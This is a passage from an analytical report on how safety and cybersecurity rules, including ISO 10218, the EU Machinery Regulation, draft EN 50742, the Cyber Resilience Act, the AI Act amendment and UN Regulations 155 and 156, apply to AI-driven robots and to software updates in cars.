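ISO 10218 has separate clauses on the payload setting and the tool position setting. An arm that estimates contact force from motor current needs the correct weight of its load. If an attacker could enter a false weight, the safety controller might miscalculate how hard the arm was pressing on someone, even with its software unaltered. Independence therefore has to cover the data that the safety functions use as well as the processor that runs them.

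A manufacturer could say in a few sentences of its advisory whether an attacker can change the safety settings, interfere with a stop or falsify the payload. Owners would then know whether they could keep people working beside the arm until they installed the update.

### Fixed tasks and trained workers

ISO 10218 is for workplaces that exclude the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. They have been told where the stop button is, and their employer can discipline anyone who tapes down an enabling switch. ANSI lists healthcare and consumer uses among those outside the standard, but adds that the same principles can be useful there.

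The distance formula has similar limits. Austrian Standards notes that ISO 13855 covers people aged 14 and over and does not consider running, jumping or falling. A child running toward a robot at 3 meters per second covers 30 centimeters in 100 milliseconds, while a walking adult covers 16. If a shop uses a higher approach speed, K, to account for this, the robot may need more clear space than the aisle has.

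Humanoids are only partly outside ISO 10218. In a comment on The Robot Report's article, a reader quotes the new definition of an industrial robot, which includes an arm on a mobile platform if it works in an industrial setting. The reader concludes that the standard can cover a humanoid's arms in a factory but not the hazards of its walking. If so, another standard would need to cover the hazard of a 35-kilogram humanoid falling on someone after a forced restart.

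ISO 10218 deliberately avoids the term "collaborative robot" because whether people can safely work alongside a robot depends on the application. An arm that is safe while stacking sponges may be unsafe while holding knives. An integrator therefore assesses a particular task, including its tool, load and surroundings, and then validates the installation. If a vision-language-action model controls the arm, a worker can change the task by typing a sentence, without anyone repeating the assessment.

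One solution is to assess a range of tasks in advance and have the controller block anything outside it. The range could specify which tools the arm may hold, its maximum load and its maximum speed near people. This would restore something like a mode selector, with permitted tasks in place of key positions. It would work well for load limits, because the arm can measure the weight of a crate. Limits that depend on recognizing an object would be less reliable, because the controller might have to identify the tool using the same model that mistakes a knife for a spoon.

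The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 introduces a class of robots, Class I, with a test of the maximum force each arm can exert. If small motors keep that force low, this physical limit holds no matter who commands the robot or what the AI misunderstands. A household robot could use the same approach for some jobs, but a robot strong enough to lift a person out of bed could not.

IEC 62443 applies more widely than ISO 10218. ISAGCA reports that it is already used in buildings, medical devices and transport. Its rule on essential functions would also make sense in a home. But like NIST's overlays, the series depends on the owner having security expertise. For a home robot, the manufacturer would have to choose the zones and security level before sale, without knowing whether the robot will share a room with a trained adult or a toddler.

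## The EU Machinery Regulation and the standard on protection against corruption

On January 20, 2027, according to EUROGIP, the EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006. From then on, manufacturers will have to settle many of these questions before they sell a machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies to machines sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. Points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of its Annex III make tampering a matter of machine safety. They require certain results, for example that connecting a device must not lead to danger, but do not specify the methods. The European standard EN 50742 is meant to supply them.

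### Which robots count as machinery

The Regulation defines machinery as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined "for a specific application" and with a drive other than human or animal effort. The warehouse arm easily meets this definition because its application is moving crates. A humanoid advertised for whatever the owner needs fits awkwardly, because its manufacturer would have to decide what its specific application is.

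The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. It would therefore not cover a robot dog built only for soldiers, but a model that any security company can buy might not qualify for the exclusion. The regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment apply to them. This exclusion probably covers robot vacuums, but it is uncertain whether it covers a humanoid that cooks and cleans. If it does, Annex III will not apply to one of the robots most likely to be used around young children.

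### What the law requires

Point 1.1.9, titled "Protection against corruption", covers both accidents and attacks. It has four main requirements:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them adequately, along with any hardware that gives access to them.
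- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence when someone intervenes in its software or changes its configuration, whether or not they had permission.

Unitree's shared setup keys would be hard to reconcile with the first requirement, since connecting a stranger's phone could make a humanoid fall over. The second requirement is less definite because the Regulation does not define "adequately".

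Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. Once researchers have published an attack, a manufacturer has a much weaker case that it was unforeseeable. The phrase "third parties" seems to exclude the manufacturer, so the provision does little to address the fear behind the US import restriction, that a government could compel a company to misuse its own robots.

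The Regulation is more specific than NIST's fail-safe control about what must happen when something fails. Under points 1.2.1 and 1.2.6, the machine must not start unexpectedly, nothing may prevent it from stopping, and it must not drop what it is holding. Point 1.2.6 applies these requirements to a lost network connection as well as a power cut, so the arm must keep holding its crate when the AI agent's server goes offline.

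The regulation also protects people who never use the machine. It defines an "exposed person" as anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone. Before a machine starts, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the zone, or the control system must prevent the start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning that leaves people time to get out of the zone or stop the machine. When an AI agent starts the arm from a server, no operator is looking at the packing table, so the control system has to prevent the start while someone is in the zone.

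The Regulation requires a machine to keep a log of each upload of safety software for five years after the upload, showing the version installed and data about the intervention. Machines that learn must also keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year. Both records are kept only to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This provision gives an injured worker no right to see them, although other laws may.

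### Machines that change their own behavior

Annex III has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where the change could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution.

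These rules partly solve the problem of a robot that adjusts its model every night and then fails its signature check every morning. The manufacturer can let the robot learn a better grip while keeping the speed limit near people in separate, signed software that learning cannot change. This separation is harder to maintain when the learned part is itself a safeguard, such as a camera system that recognizes people. The Regulation allows for such systems and lists them as examples of safety components.

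The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning after delivery clearly qualifies, but one that runs a vision-language-action model the manufacturer trained once and then froze might not, even though its owner can give it a new task at any time by typing a sentence. If frozen models don't count as self-evolving, the rule on task and movement space won't apply to many of the robots where it matters most.

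Manufacturers may also be unable to meet the requirements in full with current technology. Annex III is mandatory, but if an objective is unattainable given the state of the art, a manufacturer only has to come as close to it as possible. No known method guarantees that a large learned model will never misjudge a scene, so manufacturers of AI-driven robots will probably rely on this exception.

### EN 50742 and its two approaches

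In December 2025, CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, circulated a draft of EN 50742 for comment. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a final draft was at the formal vote stage on October 5, 2026. CENELEC may have changed details of the December draft before the vote.

Following the standard will be voluntary. But once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may not have that presumption at first, since national standards bodies would have up to 12 months to adopt the finished text. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until harmonized standards appear, manufacturers must still assess risks using current technical standards, and should consider the state of science and technology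 to avoid liability.

Under the draft in CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), every designer first does the ordinary risk assessment for machines and then assesses threats. The designer removes weaknesses that could lead to danger, for instance by disabling a port that only developers used. If a weakness cannot be removed, the designer reduces it, perhaps by adding a login. The instructions must include how the user should deal with whatever remains.

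That last step works better in a factory than in a home. The draft's example is a warning that a machine's internal network connection is only for trusted local networks. A plant engineer can follow that instruction, but a family will connect a new robot to the same Wi-Fi as the television.

The draft also forbids security measures that harm functional safety. Designers who add cryptography have to verify that the extra response time creates no danger. The relocated laser scanner in the warehouse is an example of this problem.

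The manufacturer can then choose between two approaches, which the draft treats as equally acceptable. Approach A is the standard's own method, in which the designer gives each safety function a level of protection. Approach B applies only some of the requirements in the IEC 62443 series to safety functions, mostly at security level 2, and is convenient for companies that already use the series. One of these requirements, deterministic output, is that equipment must go to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation.

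Approach B applies the same set of requirements to an isolated press and a robot connected to the internet, although the development process in IEC 62443 may lead a company to add more. Under Approach A, the requirements depend on the danger. Neither approach requires confidentiality, so a robot could meet the standard even if a stranger could watch through its cameras.

### Four levels of protection

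Approach A has four safety-related security levels, SRSL0 to SRSL3. SRSL0 adds no requirements and is for completely isolated safety functions. Few functions will qualify, because under the draft even a technician's temporarily attached laptop counts as a connection. The other levels require the following.

| Subject | SRSL1 | SRSL2 | SRSL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, programs and devices | Authenticate them | Authenticate them | Authenticate each one uniquely |
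| Changes to safety software or settings | Require authorization | Require authorization | Require specific privileges, such as a role |
| Integrity of safety software and settings | Check at startup | Check at startup and periodically | Check cryptographically at startup and periodically |
| Startup | Protect and check the process | Protect and check the process | Use secure boot |
| Messages | Verify integrity | Verify integrity | Use cryptography that rejects altered or replayed messages |
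| Inputs | Check against limits | Also check format, type and meaning | Also check context and protocol |
| Origin of safety software at installation | No requirement | Verify, for example with a signature | Verify with a signature or equivalent |

The lower levels are weak against a deliberate attacker. The draft accepts a device's identifier as a means of authentication, which another device can often copy. It also accepts checksums for integrity at SRSL1 and SRSL2. A checksum is a number calculated from the data. It is good at revealing accidental damage, but someone who alters the data on purpose can usually calculate a new one. Unitree's weakly protected updates would break a rule on origin only at SRSL2 and above.

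To choose a level, the designer estimates the attack potential, meaning how likely an attack is to succeed. This likelihood depends on how capable the attacker is, how long the opportunity lasts and how exposed the machine is. The designer then considers whether an injury caused by the attack would be reversible.

| Attack potential | Irreversible injury | Reversible injury |
|---|---|---|
| Low | SRSL1 | SRSL1 |
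| Moderate | SRSL2 | SRSL1 may be enough |
| Significant | SRSL3 | SRSL2 may be enough |
| Critical | SRSL3 | SRSL3 |

Designers may not lower the level by arguing that nobody would want to attack their machine. CENELEC reasons that nobody can predict whether an attacker will try. The rule is sensible because small manufacturers often assume they are too obscure to be targets. However, the draft applies it unevenly, because its descriptions of the levels still refer to the likelihood of an attack.

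### A radio-controlled crane

IBF Solutions reports that the standard contains two worked examples, a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane. The crane assessment below is an illustration, not CENELEC's result.

A truck-mounted crane might lift pallets onto a roadside building site while the driver stands nearby with a radio remote control. The crane must stop when he releases the lever. Exposure is high, because radio signals pass through the site fence. The opportunity is short, perhaps 20 minutes per delivery. The capability an attacker needs depends on the radio. If the remote sends the same code every time, someone with cheap equipment could record the command to lower the load and replay it while a worker stands underneath.

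This points to a significant attack potential, and a falling pallet can kill, so the stopping function needs SRSL3. At SRSL2, the manufacturer could protect each message with a checksum, and the crane would accept the recorded command because its checksum would still be correct. At SRSL3, the crane has to detect the replay, for example by rejecting any message whose serial number it has already received.

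Using a cable instead of a radio might reduce the attack potential to low and the level to SRSL1. If the manufacturer then added remote maintenance over the internet, any safety function the maintenance account could alter, such as the load limit, would probably need SRSL3. Designers therefore have a good reason to keep safety functions off networks, because it saves them work.

### "Vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards"

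This sentence appears in the introduction to the December draft and again in its requirements. It explains why Approach A concentrates on safety functions.

The reasoning comes from the order in which machine designers work. They first list every hazard, meaning every potential source of injury, and then add protective measures. A lathe's spinning axis can catch a sleeve whether or not anyone has hacked the lathe. An intruder who disables the switch on the safety door exposes the operator to a hazard already on the list, but cannot add a new one. Since nobody can estimate how likely an attack is, the designer assesses what a successful one would do to the protective measures.

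This is convincing for a lathe or a packaging machine. It gives the designer a limited job, because the safety functions to protect are known and the designer has already estimated how badly each hazard could hurt someone.

The manufacturer of a general-purpose robot that can pick up any tool might list collisions, crushed fingers, dropped loads and falls as hazards, and limit the robot's speed and force. An intruder could then alter the AI model so that the robot takes a knife from a drawer and moves it slowly toward someone. The knife, which is not part of the machine, could injure that person even though the robot stays within its speed and force limits and every safety function works as designed.

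A defender of the sentence would reply that the manufacturer listed the hazards poorly. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a robot sold to handle any tool will obviously handle knives. On this view, the intruder exploited a hazard that already existed.

That reply keeps the sentence correct but does not help the designer much. The list now needs an entry such as "injury from whatever the robot is holding", which has no obvious safety function. A controller can compare a speed with a limit, but no single measurement covers knives, boiling water and blowtorches. Approach A assigns levels to safety functions, so neither this hazard nor the model that chose the knife gets a level. A manufacturer could therefore protect the speed limit at SRSL3 and leave the model file open to anyone on the network.

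A careful assessor might still object on the basis of the draft's general clauses, which cover any software and data that could influence safety and require protection for every accessible interface that can affect it, but the detailed requirements are attached to the levels. Logging has a similar gap. The draft requires a machine to record changes to safety software and safety settings, but not failed attempts, and the minimum record does not include who made a change. Replacing the AI model might go unrecorded if the manufacturer does not rely on the model to reduce risk.

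The Machinery Regulation itself fits poorly with the sentence. Point 1.1.9 prohibits connections that lead to a hazardous situation, without limiting this to failed safety functions. The Regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" also includes changes made by digital means that create a new hazard. If an owner can create a new hazard by changing software, an intruder who makes the same change presumably can too.

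The idea seems to remain in the final draft. IBF Solutions' October account, written during the vote, still describes the standard as focused on keeping known safety functions effective and "not on new hazards", though it does not quote the sentence.

A manufacturer could fix much of this without waiting for a new edition by making the choice of tool a safety function. In a factory, each approved tool could carry a coded chip, and a separate controller could stop the arm if the gripper closed on anything else. That check would be assigned a level like any other safety function. The check would not work in a kitchen, where knives have no chips, so a household robot would need a narrower task or much less strength, though even a weak robot can cut someone with a sharp knife.

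### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Machinery Regulation covers cybersecurity only where it affects safety. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including robot vacuums. It requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable flaws, protect them against unauthorized access, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The Act also protects the confidentiality of data, so it covers privacy breaches such as a stranger watching through a robot vacuum's camera.

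Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This would not have forced Unitree, Ghost Robotics or SharkNinja to report what researchers found, because no attackers were known to be exploiting those flaws. The duty to fix flaws matters more in such cases, and it begins on December 11, 2027, along with most of the Act's other duties. The general standards are still being prepared. CYS, the Cypriot standards body, listed two of them, on vocabulary and risk management, as being under formal vote until October 9, 2026.

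| Date | Law | Change for a robot manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Must report actively exploited flaws |
| January 20, 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Annex III applies to new machines |
| December 11, 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Most other duties apply, including security updates |
| August 2, 2028 | Machinery Regulation, as amended | Requirements for high-risk AI should apply |

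The Cyber Resilience Act overlaps considerably with the Machinery Regulation. If outsiders can alter the warehouse arm's updates, the manufacturer may breach both laws, and one good signature system would meet many of the requirements of both. The Cyber Resilience Act is broader because it also covers software unrelated to safety, including an AI model that no safety function relies on, so it is the better remedy for the unprotected model file.

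### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to these systems, including the one that defines which systems are high-risk. The Commission must write the other requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, including those on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

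AI in a machine is high-risk if the product needs an assessment by an outside body and the AI is either a safety component or the machine itself. Under the new definition, AI is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that detects people near a robot arm clearly qualifies. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or automation in ways unrelated to safety, such as a program that schedules orders, does not.

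The model that steers the arm is the difficult case. Its purpose is automation, but if it fails, the arm may hit someone. The manufacturer could argue that the model's failure endangers nobody because a separate safety controller would prevent the injury. That argument is reasonable when the hazard is the arm's speed, but weak when the hazard is a knife. The Machinery Regulation adds to the confusion by defining "safety component" differently, as a part that is sold separately and that the machine does not need in order to function. This definition excludes the model.

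In IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, Agustín Reyna of BEUC, the European consumer organization, argues that the amendment removes critical AI systems from the rules and that later Commission acts could weaken safeguards. The amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so BEUC's fear may prove unfounded, but that depends on what the Commission writes. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the text. If the text is late, neither the AI Act's requirements nor their replacement will apply to high-risk AI in machines after August 2, 2028.

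A high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act automatically satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Under the amendment, this rule no longer applies directly to machinery, so robot manufacturers will be able to use it only if the Commission recreates it. DIGITALEUROPE objects that medical devices, which include medical robots, are still subject to both the AI Act and their own product law.

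The AI requirements matter to the person beside the robot because they are the most likely of these rules to address mistakes by a model that nobody has tampered with. The Cyber Resilience Act does not help if a correctly signed model mistakes a hand for a crate. The Machinery Regulation prohibits errors in control logic that lead to hazardous situations, but it has no specific tests for how accurate a learned model must be.

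### Planned updates

All these laws focus on the machine as the manufacturer sells it, but an AI-driven robot may change a lot afterward. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. If the manufacturer planned an update that enables a robot to use a drill, the update is not a substantial modification, even though the drill brings a new hazard.

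Manufacturers are supposed to deal with such updates in advance, because they must aim to eliminate risks over the machine's whole lifetime, including those from digital changes they foresee. They can do this for a new speed setting, but a manufacturer selling a robot in 2027 cannot test a model it will train in 2029. Under the Regulation's definition of a substantial modification, the manufacturer also does not have to return for approval when the model is ready, although carmakers must do so for some updates.

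## Cars: approving software updates to a machine already in use

In July 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet and turned off its engine on an elevated freeway in St. Louis. The driver had agreed to take part. Tom's Guide's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Cars for Remote-Hack Fix* reports that Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles three days after the researchers went public, apparently at the urging of federal regulators. CERT/CC's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a notice from a US center that coordinates reports of software flaws, locates the flaw in UConnect, the software behind the car's touchscreen and internet connection. According to Fortune (2015), the recall update was meant to keep hackers out of the engine, steering and other systems, and the company knew of no injuries.

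Fiat Chrysler had already written the update when the public heard about the attack, but it had not publicized the update, and the recall sent owners to a dealer to get it. Fixing the network, outside the cars, was quicker. *FCA Recalls 1.4 Million Cars Over Hacking*, an article on Cars.com, reports the company's statement that it had done this by July 23, which blocked that particular attack for every car at once. SharkNinja later repaired its vacuums in the cloud in much the same way. But a network fix leaves the flaw in the car, and anyone who finds another way to reach it could still exploit it.

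Many carmakers can now update cars over the mobile network. They can send a security patch to a million cars without dealer visits, and can also change the steering of those cars overnight, long after an authority tested and approved it. Two UN regulations, number 155 on cybersecurity and number 156 on software updates, require carmakers to manage both kinds of update as a condition of sale.

### Approving the company and the car

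The EU, Japan and many other countries use type approval. An authority examines a sample of a new design, and once it approves the design, the manufacturer may build and sell any number of copies. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own cars and orders recalls if it finds a problem later, so neither regulation binds carmakers there.

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires two approvals. The authority first certifies the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, its procedures for finding, treating and monitoring security risks, for at most three years. It then approves each vehicle type, using tests on an actual vehicle and the manufacturer's documents. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored any threat on the regulation's list or did too little testing.

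That list covers more threats than most of the robot rules do. It includes stolen signing keys, owners tricked into installing malware, and employees who abuse their access to the servers that communicate with cars. Including employees addresses only part of the concern behind the US import restriction on robots, because the manufacturer writes the risk assessment and is unlikely to list itself as the attacker.

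After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor for attacks, report to the authority at least once a year, and deal with serious flaws "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define in days. These duties continue until the last vehicle of the type is off the road, which can be much longer than the five years of updates that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act normally requires. The end of that period is unclear in practice. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarizes UN documents on vehicle rules, describes a request for guidance on which authority the manufacturer should answer to once production has stopped.

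According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation applies to all new vehicles in the EU from July 7, 2024, and to new vehicle types in Great Britain from June 1, 2026. It applies to motorcycles in the EU from December 2027. IGARR's *MotorcyclesEU* (2025) explains that EU lawmakers excluded vehicles already subject to UN R155 from the Cyber Resilience Act because they considered the protection comparable.

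### One update from start to finish

Regulation 156 covers cars, trucks, buses, trailers and farm tractors that can receive software updates. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the official Spanish edition of the original text, requires a second certificate for the company's software update management system. This certificate also lasts up to three years. Glama's *un-r156.json*, an unofficial copy, has the English wording.

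Suppose a researcher finds that a stranger can send false messages to a car's steering controller, and the manufacturer writes a patch.

The first requirement is authenticity. The manufacturer must protect updates from tampering before they are installed, and the car must reject invalid ones. The regulation requires reasonable protection without naming a method, though a digital signature is the obvious choice. Unitree's robots would have trouble meeting this requirement because outsiders could imitate their update protection.

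**Effect on approved functions.** The manufacturer works out which cars need the patch, whether it is compatible with their last recorded hardware and software, and which other systems depend on the steering controller. It must then decide whether the patch affects anything an authority has approved, and record that decision.

A carmaker can give the approved software a number called an RXSWIN. In an example from UL, a testing and certification company, the number for steering software would begin with "RX79", because steering falls under UN Regulation 79, followed by the manufacturer's own identifier for the software. An inspector can read the number through the diagnostic port that mechanics use. It has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may have different patches. To tell them apart, the manufacturer keeps a register of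 the software versions covered by each number, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. The regulation on software updates accepts checksums for this purpose, although they are weak against deliberate tampering.

**Installation.** A car must not lose its steering at 70 miles an hour because an update is restarting the controller. If installing an update while driving may be unsafe, the manufacturer must prevent anyone from driving the car until installation finishes. The battery needs enough charge for the update and a possible recovery. If completing the update requires a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, it can proceed only with a qualified person present or in control. The manufacturer must be able to tell the user beforehand what will change and how long the update will take, but the regulation doesn't give the user a right to refuse it.

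If an update fails halfway, the car must either return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Returning to the previous version also brings back any flaw the update was meant to fix, which an attacker may want. Regulation 155 lists an attack in which someone replays old messages to downgrade a controller's software. The manufacturer therefore has to let the car return to old software after a failed installation while preventing an attacker from downgrading it at any other time.

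### Fast patches and fixed designs

Security staff want to install a patch as soon as it works, because attackers can study a published flaw and use it against every car that still has it. But type approval assumes that the car on the road is the same as the car the authority tested. For example, a steering patch might add a cryptographic check to each message and delay the response by 10 milliseconds. At 30 meters per second, the car would travel another 30 centimeters before it began to turn. That may be harmless, but the authority tested the car without the delay.

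Regulation 156 sorts updates by their effect on the car's approval. The manufacturer checks whether the update changes any value that the authority used to approve a system, adds or enables a function that was absent at approval, or means that the old test results no longer cover the car. If it does none of these, the manufacturer can record its reasoning and send the update without waiting for permission. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs a decision from the authority, which may accept the change under the existing approval, ask for more tests, extend the approval or refuse.

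The examples below are illustrative, and an authority might classify some of them differently.

| Update | Effect on what the authority approved | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Repair to a music app that keeps crashing | None | Record it and send it |
| Patch for the cellular modem | None on driving, but the security documents may change | Send it under Regulation 156; notify the authority if Regulation 155 requires it |
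| Steering patch that adds a delay | The old steering tests may no longer apply | Test again, and probably extend the approval |
| Update that turns on automatic lane changes | A new driving function | Extended or new approval |
| Retrained driving model | Possibly every driving function | Unsettled |

This is a sensible compromise for ordinary software. If such rules had existed in 2015, a patch confined to the Jeep's touchscreen software could probably have gone out quickly. The weakness is that the manufacturer decides whether an update affects an approval, and a company with a known flaw in a million cars has a strong reason to decide that its patch does not. ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024), Indian guidance on a similar national rule, also leaves it to the manufacturer to assess whether an update directly or indirectly affects an approval.

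The authority can inspect the records later and withdraw the company's update certificate. A company that loses its certificate under Regulation 155 can also lose its vehicle approvals. Regulation 156 is less strict, since existing approvals remain valid when the update certificate expires.

The legal position is also less clear once a car has an owner, because type approval was designed for new vehicles. In the slides *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, Zastrow (2021), a carmakers' representative, treated updates that affect type approval as an open legal question for registered cars. The responsible UN group was still discussing updates to vehicles in use in September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal for non-mandatory guidance that covers such updates.

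### When the update is a retrained model

Some driving systems are now "end-to-end", meaning that one learned model turns camera and other sensor data into driving decisions. Regulation 156 defines software as digital data and instructions. New model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) therefore seem to count as a software update, but the sorting questions are much harder to answer.

Suppose a company retrains its model because the old one brakes late for cyclists at dusk. Retraining may adjust millions of weights, and the weights that help the car recognize a cyclist may also affect how it merges or responds to a police officer's hand signal. The effects are harder to trace than those of a repair to a conventional program, where an engineer can usually identify the lines that changed and the functions that use them. The regulation requires the manufacturer to document which functions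 an update may affect, and after retraining, the only safe option may be to list them all.

Strictly, then, none of the old test results cover the new model, and repeating them on the road takes a long time. If serious crashes happen at a rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e<sup>−pn</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a company needs enough crash-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

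n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

To test whether a model has fewer than one serious crash per million miles, a company would need to drive it 3 million miles without a crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need 20 days. A company that retrains every two weeks would replace each model before finishing the test. Testing for a rate below one death per 100 million miles would take the same fleet more than five years.

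Companies can shorten this with simulation and by replaying recorded situations that earlier models had difficulty with. They can also run the new model in cars without letting it steer and compare its choices with the old model's. Most retrained models probably behave like their predecessors in almost every situation, but the authority needs to know about the exceptions, and releasing the update to a few cars first would reveal only the more common ones.

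Retraining also means that a security patch can change how the car drives. Suppose researchers find that a sticker on a stop sign makes the model ignore the sign. The fastest lasting fix may be to retrain the model, which is also the fix with the widest effect on driving. In the meantime, the company could take a measure such as keeping its cars off the affected streets, much as Fiat Chrysler blocked the Jeep attack in the network. Switching a function off also needs some care, because Regulation 156 makes manufacturers assess whether an update disables anything the law requires.

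### Have the rules made cars safer?

The clearest effect of Regulation 155 so far has been on what carmakers sell. Porsche stopped selling the gasoline Macan and its 718 sports cars in the EU in 2024 because it did not want to redesign their older electronics to comply. The regulation can therefore keep a profitable car off the market, which few voluntary standards could do. The withdrawals do not prove that the cars were easy to attack or that their replacements are harder to attack. Thousands of the same models stayed on the road.

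The authorities' findings from inspecting manufacturers would be better evidence, but few of these findings are public. Under Regulation 155, authorities share approvals and assessment methods through a secure database, and manufacturers send annual reports to the authority, but nobody has to publish the results. At a UN meeting in 2025, several delegations opposed having countries automatically recognize each other's management system certificates, a hint that authorities don't regard one another's audits as interchangeable.

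Public US recalls show how much software delivery has improved since the Jeep. In May 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled about 1,200 cars that could drive into gates and chains. It had installed the corrected software before it announced the recall. In December 2025, it recalled about 3,000 cars over their behavior around stopped school buses, again with a software remedy. Austin's school district had reported more violations in November, after Waymo told the district that it had updated the software. A fleet owner can install a repair in every car within days and still find that it doesn't fully work. Neither case involved an intruder, so these recalls are evidence about updating but provide little evidence about security.

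### The new rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The two regulations have largely the same technical content. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says that UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, while a separate global technical regulation lets each country write the requirements into its own law, including by self-certification. A country need not incorporate the global technical regulation if it gives its reasons, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

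Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified governments of it on July 30, 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

The new rules suit retrained models better than older vehicle regulations do. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official explains that they rely more on the company's safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer can revise the argument when it retrains the model, and monitoring may catch what the tests missed. But the authority has to judge the argument, which takes more expertise than scoring a pass-or-fail test, and monitoring catches some problems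 only after a collision.

It is still undecided how large a change should require the manufacturer to go back to the authority. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes a list of remaining work that includes "system updates and thresholds". The list also includes remote assistance, in which a person at a distance helps a stuck car, as a subject that the original rules did not address. Remote assistance is an access control issue because anyone who can assist a driverless car can influence where it goes.

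Governments and companies seem reluctant to write special rules for learned models. In a status update from Japan, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the common view was that Regulation 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems and that regulators should not treat them as a special case. Retraining was still discussed, and Japan wants to consider possible amendments. Another proposal, described by GlobalAutoRegs, would add an AI management system to the existing ones for safety, security and updates, with procedures for controlling changes to a model. The additional certificate would make someone at the company responsible for retraining, but it would not show authorities whether a retrained model is safer than the one it replaces.

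The forum is still adding even the identification number to its regulations. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, it was working on amendments to add common software identification rules to its regulations on braking, steering and several other systems.

### What robots could borrow

Most of the installation procedure would work on a robot with small changes. A humanoid, for instance, would need to be sitting down or hanging from a stand, with enough power to finish the update or restore the old version. A manufacturer could adopt these rules without waiting for a regulator.

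Sorting updates is harder to copy because it depends on someone having already approved a design, and most countries have no type-approval authority for robots. A manufacturer could use its own list of safety functions as the baseline, and ask an independent laboratory to retest the robot whenever an update affects a speed limit, a stopping function or the data they use. This would miss the update that teaches a robot to use a drill, if the speed and force limits stay the same. A requirement in Regulation 156 would catch it, because manufacturers must also record whether an update adds or alters any function compared with when the vehicle was registered. The EU's Machinery Regulation would be stronger if it required the same record for planned updates.

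Regulation 156 defines an update as a package used to upgrade software to a new version. A robot that adjusts its own model every night receives no package, so there is nothing to sign, assess or number. The robot could instead send what it has learned to the manufacturer, which would test the result and return it as an ordinary update. The robot would then learn more slowly, and its owner would have to let data leave the home or workplace.

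Cars also have institutions that took decades to build. Governments register cars and inspect them regularly, and every car has a standard port where an inspector can read the software number. A robot may have no such port, and after a resale the manufacturer may not know who owns it. Because cars have one job, an authority can decide in advance what to test. Some robots may eventually be regulated as vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups identified delivery robots as a use that might need its own vehicle category in the future.

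For other robots, certifying the manufacturer's update process looks more achievable than approving each design. An auditor can check how a company protects its signing keys, tests its patches and recovers from a failed installation without first deciding what a general-purpose humanoid is for. Hospitals and warehouses could require such a certificate in their purchasing contracts, even in countries with no robot authority. Households lack that bargaining power and are also more exposed if a young robot company goes bankrupt, because there may be nobody left to write the patches it had a duty to supply for the life of the machine.

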